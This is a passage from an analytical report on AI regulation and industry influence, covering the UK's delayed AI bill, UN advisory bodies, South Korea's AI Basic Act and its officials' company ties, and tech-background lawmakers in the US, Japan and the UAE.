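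In the King's speech of July 2024, which set out its programme, the government mentioned requirements for developers of the most powerful models but named no bill. Ministers repeatedly postponed the promised law and had still not introduced it by the end of 2025. The institute still had no legal right to see a model before release and depended on companies' cooperation.

Clifford did not call for the bill in his plan, but there is no public evidence that he asked ministers to drop it. Reports that ministers had delayed the bill again came in February 2025, shortly after the plan was published. Ministers had asked Clifford for a growth plan because growth was already their priority, so the timing is weak evidence that his plan changed the government's priorities. They also had other reasons to wait, as they wanted good relations with the new Trump administration, which opposed strict AI rules,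 and were fighting with musicians, writers and publishers over copyright.

His advice was adopted far more completely than most advisers' advice is, so he clearly influenced policy. His record on safety provisions is mixed. He helped create the institute that does the testing, but then wrote a plan under which testing stayed voluntary.

### The United Nations bodies

The United Nations had even less power over AI companies than Clifford did. In October 2023 its secretary-general, António Guterres, appointed 39 people to a High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its two chairs were James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Carme Artigas, the Spanish official who led EU governments' negotiations on the AI Act that December. The members included Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Natasha Crampton, who led Microsoft's work on responsible AI, and Hiroaki Kitano, Sony's chief technology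 officer. All served in a personal capacity.

In its final report of September 2024, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the body made seven recommendations:

- an international scientific panel on AI
- regular talks between governments on AI policy
- an exchange for technical standards
- a network to build AI skills in poorer countries
- a global fund for AI
- a framework for governing training data
- a small AI office inside the United Nations

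None of these would make a company test a model or report an accident. The members considered an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but decided not to recommend one yet. Expected opposition from governments is a likelier reason than company influence. The United States and China would not have let inspectors into their leading AI companies, and a proposal they were sure to reject would have achieved little. The decision also suited OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, which would have been among the first companies inspected. The report does not attribute proposals to individual members, so outsiders cannot tell whether Manyika or Murati argued against an agency.

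Governments took up the first two ideas within days, in an agreement called the Global Digital Compact. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over the objection of the United States.

The panel's rules allow employees of AI companies to serve but bar United Nations employees. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, so Google could have two employees on the panel but not three. This limit might not cover looser connections, such as the trade association and the supervisory board seat that accounted for two of SAP's three links to the Commission's group. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.

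Panel members are supposed to assess evidence without telling governments what to do, so a company's researcher has no chance to ask for a particular exemption. The researcher could still affect how seriously governments take a danger, for instance by arguing that the evidence for it is too thin to include. That objection might be sound, but the other members would need the company's own test results to find out, and the panel has no power to demand them.

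## Executives as elected lawmakers and ministers

Lawmakers have the power to impose duties on AI companies and ministers have the power to enforce them, while expert bodies can only recommend them. The table lists people from technology companies who hold either power.

| Office holder | Company background | Office in late 2026 | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea | President of LG AI Research | Deputy prime minister and science minister | The President |
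| Ha Jung-woo, South Korea | Head of an AI research centre at Naver | Vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee | The President |
| Jay Obernolte, United States | Founder of FarSight Studios | Member of the House of Representatives | Voters, every two years |
| Alex Bores, United States | Employee of Palantir | Member of the New York State Assembly | Voters, every two years |
| Takahiro Anno, Japan | Founder of AI start-ups | Member of the House of Councillors | Voters, every six years |
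| Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, United Arab Emirates | Chair of G42 | National security adviser | The President, his brother |

Bores was never an executive, but he makes a useful comparison with Obernolte because both studied computing and they want different rules.

### From LG and Naver into the South Korean government

South Korean President Lee Jae Myung took office in June 2025 and quickly appointed people from industry to his main AI posts. *President Lee turns to technocrats as South Korea pushes for AI leadership* (Ahn, 2025) described the choices as a sign that the country was committing fully to AI.

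Bae has a doctorate in computer vision and worked for Samsung Thales, SK Telecom and LG. He became president of LG AI Research in 2021, according to *CV Kyunghoon BAE Minister of Science and ICT Korea* (2026), a profile from Austria's science ministry (BMBWF). In 2025 he also chaired an AI policy committee at KOSA, the software industry's trade association. He became science minister on 17 July 2025.

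Ha worked on AI at Naver, the country's largest search company, and was the President's senior secretary for AI from June 2025 until April 2026. He then lost a parliamentary by-election in Busan. On 30 August the President's office named him vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates AI policy across the government, according to 장 (2026), in *[종합] "李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*. The same day, the office chose Lee Hae-min, a lawmaker who had spent years at Google, for Ha's old job.

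A third former executive, Han Seong-sook, once ran Naver. Financial News' *Han Seong-sook sold three homes at a bargain* (2026) reported that Lee chose her as minister for small businesses in 2025 and that she faced a confirmation hearing in June 2026 as his nominee for prime minister.

Some scientists thought the new government had too many AI specialists. They worried that other fields of science would lose out, not that LG or Naver would gain. Oh Se-jung, a former president of Seoul National University, described this concern in *New science minister faces urgent tasks in AI, research and talent retention*.

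### What the AI Basic Act requires

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, before Bae or Ha took office, and it came into force on 22 January 2026. The Act leaves many details to a decree and guidelines from the science ministry. As minister, Bae could therefore make the Act's duties lighter or heavier in practice, but only the Assembly could remove a duty.

Many of the duties concern high-impact AI, meaning AI used where it could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights, such as in medical care or hiring. Companies must manage the risks of these systems, protect users, assign people to supervise the systems and plan how to explain their results. Under the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they must also keep records for five years and describe these measures on their websites,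 except for trade secrets. A company that offers a service counts as having met these duties under the decree if the developer has met them.

Developers of very large models must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and set up a system for handling safety incidents. The draft decree applies this duty to models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. California uses the same threshold, and the European Union's is ten times lower.

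A common rule of thumb estimates training calculations as 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, or 6% of the Korean threshold, so the duty would not apply.

Korean developers' models, including those of LG and Naver, were probably all below the threshold in 2025 and therefore exempt from the duty on very large models. The ministry said it had chosen the figure in line with foreign rules, which is plausible given California's threshold. To show that Bae raised the threshold to help LG, a critic would need an earlier draft with a lower one.

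The Act caps fines at 30 million won, or about $20,000, which would hardly affect a company as large as Naver. The ministry's power to investigate may matter more, because an investigation can reveal a fault that the company would rather hide.

### Who asked for the delay in fines

Industry had already asked for a delay before Bae or Ha had a government post. At a National Assembly hearing on 25 February 2025, the head of the Korea Internet Corporations Association asked for a grace period of two to three years for the Act's regulatory parts, according to Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. MLex's *Lawmakers propose delaying regulation measures in South Korea AI law* (2025) reported that Hwang Jung-a, a lawmaker from Lee's Democratic Party, proposed a bill in April to postpone Articles 31 to 35 by three years. Those articles contain most of the Act's safety provisions,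 including the duties on high-impact AI and very large models.

The previous government had also been softening the law. That spring it said it might ease the rules on investigations through the decree, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*.

By 18 June 2025, five days before Lee nominated Bae, the ministry already had a plan to suspend fines. It told the new president's planning team in a report that a suspension would have a similar effect to delaying the fine provision itself (cited in Yoo, 2025, *South Korea may delay AI law's fine provision for some time*). Ha had been in his post for three days, so neither man is likely to have started the plan.

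Bae supported delaying the fine provision in South Korea's AI law at his confirmation hearing on 14 July, as Yoo reported in *South Korea science minister nominee backs delaying AI law's fine provision* (2025). He also told lawmakers that the law needed revision because it focused on promoting industry, and that the government should strictly prevent misuse of AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *Confirmation Hearing Ends After 9 Hours*.

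Pressure for a longer or wider delay continued after he became minister. On 13 October the Business Software Alliance, a lobby group for software companies, urged parliament to temporarily suspend companies' obligations, according to *BSA Urges South Korea to Delay AI Law's Regulatory Provisions* (Yoo, 2025). Later that month Hwang again asked for a three-year delay, this time for start-ups facing fines or investigations. According to Asia Business Daily's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*, Bae replied that the ministry was considering a grace period of more than a year for fines and might also grant one for investigations.

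On 12 November the ministry announced that it would suspend fines for at least a year. According to the US International Trade Administration, it has generally put off investigations too, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. The IAPP opinion article *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* argued that the ministry had postponed any real consequences.

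Bae approved a delay that companies wanted, but the idea did not come from him, and he committed to a shorter delay than Hwang or the internet companies had requested. Before he took office, a KOSA council he chaired announced a forum on the Act whose speakers included a ministry official and a Naver lawyer, according to Venture Square's *The Super-Large AI Promotion Council Holds a Discussion Forum*. The forum was to cover how to implement the law and support industry, and the announcement did not mention a delay. KOSA's submissions to the ministry from that period would be better evidence of what Bae had wanted as an executive.

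KOSA also runs the ministry's help desk for companies with questions about the Act. As a trade association, it knows what confuses its members, but its answers may become the working interpretation of the law while the ministry conducts few investigations. Bae's former position at KOSA makes the arrangement awkward, even if he had no part in choosing it.

### The end of the grace period

The first grace period ends in January 2027, possibly before companies know exactly which systems count as high-impact. The ministry was revising its criteria in September and hoped to finish in January, or by mid-2027 at the latest, according to Seoul Shinmun's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). In August, the Business Software Alliance asked the ministry to hold back its notice on how developers of very large models should meet their safety duty.

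Electronic Times reported that the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked in December for a longer suspension of fines because the detailed standards were still unfinished. The request is a better test of Bae's influence than the first delay, because he has been minister for well over a year. His ministry writes the standards, so if it finishes them late, it will have contributed to the reason for postponing enforcement again.

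In September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies were calling for slower development, Bae wrote that South Korea could not risk slowing down but needed brakes that worked, according to iNews24. 박 (2026) reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* that Bae's ministry's planned budget for 2027 includes more than 6 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion won for safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1.

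Computing equipment costs much more than employing people to test models, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in priorities. But 30 billion won is about $20 million, far less than Britain's AI Security Institute receives in a year.

Ha has influence over later laws. On 6 November the strategy committee adopted a framework for AI legislation, centred on the AI Basic Act, for ministries to follow when they write or amend their own laws. Ha told the meeting that lawmakers had introduced 477 AI bills in the current parliament, at more than four times the previous parliament's monthly rate, according to Electronic Times. Consistent laws would be easier to obey, but the framework could spread the Basic Act's weak points, such as its small fines, to areas where a ministry might have chosen stricter rules.

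### Shares and the state-backed models

In August 2025, with Bae and Ha in office, the government chose five organisations, including both men's former employers, to develop Korean AI models with public money, data and computing power. The five were LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage, according to *Upstage faces IPO uncertainty amid ex-presidential secretary's shareholding controversy* (Jun, 2026).

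LG and Naver were among the country's strongest AI developers and might well have won under any minister. Ha's position in the President's office did not keep Naver in the competition for long. In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI after a first evaluation, and it objected to Naver's use of part of a Chinese model. LG stayed in with the highest score. An investigator checking for favouritism would want to know who set the criteria and who scored the models.

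Korean law requires senior officials to sell shares connected to their duties, or put them in a blind trust, if they are worth more than a set amount. In a blind trust, a trustee controls the shares and decides when to sell them. Bae's known tie to the programme was his former job at LG, while Ha also had a stake in Upstage.

Ha had become an adviser to Upstage in 2021, with Naver's permission, and the company paid him in shares that would vest over six years. Upstage told *The Korea Times* that when he entered government, he sold 4,444 unvested shares back to its chief executive for 100 won each, as his contract required. The other 5,556 went into a blind trust.

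Hong Jong-ki, a lawyer close to Ha's election opponent, found the price suspicious because the shares were reportedly trading for tens of thousands of won. He suggested that the chief executive might be holding them for Ha until Ha left office. The number of shares partly supports Upstage's account. If Ha earned 10,000 shares in equal monthly amounts over six years, he would have earned 5,556 after 40 months, and he had been an adviser for at least 41. This is consistent with an ordinary contract but does not rule out a private promise to return the shares.

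Upstage also received 560 billion won from a government-backed fund. Edaily's *하정우 논란 다시 보니…‘7명 스타트업’ 시절 일을 현재 잣대로 재단했나* (2026) asked whether critics were applying today's standards to work Ha did when the company had seven people. Ha may have had innocent reasons for becoming an adviser, but that does not settle what he should have done in 2025. Until the trustee sells the shares, an official with a blind trust still knows which company's success would make them money.

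Whether Ha took part in choosing Upstage matters most. Recusal would have dealt with the conflict more completely than the trust did. Article 9 of the Act covers the exclusion and recusal of members of the strategy committee he now helps to lead, according to a list of the Act's articles from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026).

### Obernolte and Bores

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, founded a video game company and has a master's degree in AI. He joined the US House of Representatives in 2021. In 2024 he and the Democrat Ted Lieu led a House task force on AI, whose report made 89 recommendations. He chairs the science committee's research subcommittee and sits on the energy and commerce committee, which handles many bills on technology companies.

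Obernolte wants Congress to set national rules for AI and limit what states can do. In 2025 he defended the budget bill's ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, a provision the Senate removed. He has since worked with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Business Software Alliance has published a response to the draft.

He argues that start-ups, unlike large companies, cannot afford the lawyers needed to follow fifty sets of state rules. This argument is reasonable for rules that cover every company that uses AI, but weaker for the California safety law, which exempts start-ups from its heaviest duties.

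Obernolte wants Congress to preempt state AI laws and expand the federal testing centre. If Congress did both but did not require companies to submit their models, the government would know more about AI risks, but companies would have fewer duties. The effect on safety would depend on whether companies still cooperated once states could no longer regulate them.

His views are more likely to come from his experience of running a small business than from financial interest. A game studio would gain little from blocking incident reports on the most powerful models, even if its founder still owned it.

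Alex Bores, a Democrat with a master's degree in computer science, worked at the data analysis company Palantir before joining the New York State Assembly in 2023. He sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after securing changes that weakened it, including a cut in the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million.

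When Bores ran for Congress, the political fund Leading the Future made him its first target in a fight over AI rules. Its backers included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, where Bores had also worked.

Babenko and colleagues, who studied executives in Congress, would count Obernolte as a business politician but not Bores. The two men's positions fit the finding that business politicians tend to vote against consumer groups. Party affiliation could explain the difference just as well, because Republicans in Congress were generally more willing to override state AI laws.

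Writing a strict AI law also doesn't require technical training. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's, is a lawyer. Anyone arguing that expertise matters would need to find a provision in the RAISE Act that Bores got right because of his training and that Wiener or a hired adviser would have missed.

### Takahiro Anno in Japan

Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer and science fiction writer, won a seat in Japan's upper house in July 2025, two months after founding his party, Team Mirai. The party, which he leads, won 11 seats in the lower house in February 2026.

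Anno has mostly asked the government to use AI rather than restrict it. He wants politicians to use language models to sort and summarise large numbers of public comments, a method he calls "broad listening". His party has also built open-source software that explains bills and shows how politicians spend money. These tools could help citizens notice a bad rule, but they are not safety provisions.

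Anno's election came too late to affect Japan's main AI law, which parliament passed in May 2025. The law has no fines. It lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance, and companies are expected to cooperate. As a legislator, Anno could propose stricter duties.

More government spending on AI would benefit many AI companies, possibly including ones Anno helped found. Japanese lawmakers must report their assets but do not have to sell their shares. The open-source software reduces the concern a little, because other parties and agencies can copy it without paying him or his party.

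Anno may be the clearest case here of an engineer using technical skill in office. His party can build a tool and show it to ministries instead of only describing what they should buy. This would count as expertise transfer if, for example, a ministry used the software to sort comments on a draft AI rule and, as a result, corrected a fault its staff had missed.

### Capture where the regulator owns the company

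Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed is national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president. He chairs G42, an Abu Dhabi company that develops AI and runs data centres, and MGX, an investment company that has put money into American AI developers. Since 2024 he has also chaired the council that oversees Abu Dhabi's AI policy. He can therefore help set policy that G42 has to follow while running G42 and investing in its partners.

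Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture is hard to apply in the United Arab Emirates. G42 has no need to lobby its own chairman, and Emiratis have little freedom to challenge their rulers' view of the public interest. The country has no comprehensive AI safety law, so an investigator would often have no earlier rule to compare with a later one.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the government and G42 have separate aims. If they do, a critic could call this complete capture of the state by the company, but it is about as convincing that the state may be using G42 to attract investment and strengthen its ties with Washington.

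There can still be a conflict of interest, because that does not depend on who influenced whom. If the council considered requiring outside audits of AI in hospitals, Sheikh Tahnoon would have a financial interest in the decision as chairman of G42, which might have to pay for the audits. An investigator could also check whether G42 got exemptions that its competitors did not, or whether officials enforced a rule only against foreign companies.

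A ruler who owns an AI company has some reason to care about safety. If a hospital system failed, the state might pay for the damage and lose the trust of foreign investors, while an ordinary shareholder would lose only the value of their shares. But foreign workers and their families make up most of the population and have no vote. If the harm fell mainly on them, the ruling family might feel much less pressure to prevent it.

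The firmest limits on G42 have come from abroad. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, it agreed to remove Chinese equipment and accept security conditions that the American government had helped negotiate. Those conditions protect American technology from China, but they were not written to protect patients in Abu Dhabi from faulty models.

### Ties, voters and views

Bae had already left LG when he backed the delay in fines, so cutting that tie did not make him support stricter enforcement.

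Elections gave voters only limited control over the people in these cases. Ha's opponent kept the Upstage shares in the news throughout the Busan by-election campaign, and Ha lost. Voters may have had other reasons to reject him, such as his party or local issues, but they could not keep him out of AI policy. The President appointed him to another senior AI post less than three months later. Voters can remove Obernolte or Anno more directly, if they care enough about AI to vote on it.

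An industry background also does not reliably predict which rules an official will support. Bores worked for a technology company and wrote one of the strictest state laws on powerful models. Hwang was a space scientist at a public research institute before entering parliament, and she twice asked for a three-year delay to South Korea's AI rules. That was longer than the delay Bae, the former head of LG's AI laboratory, had agreed to give companies.
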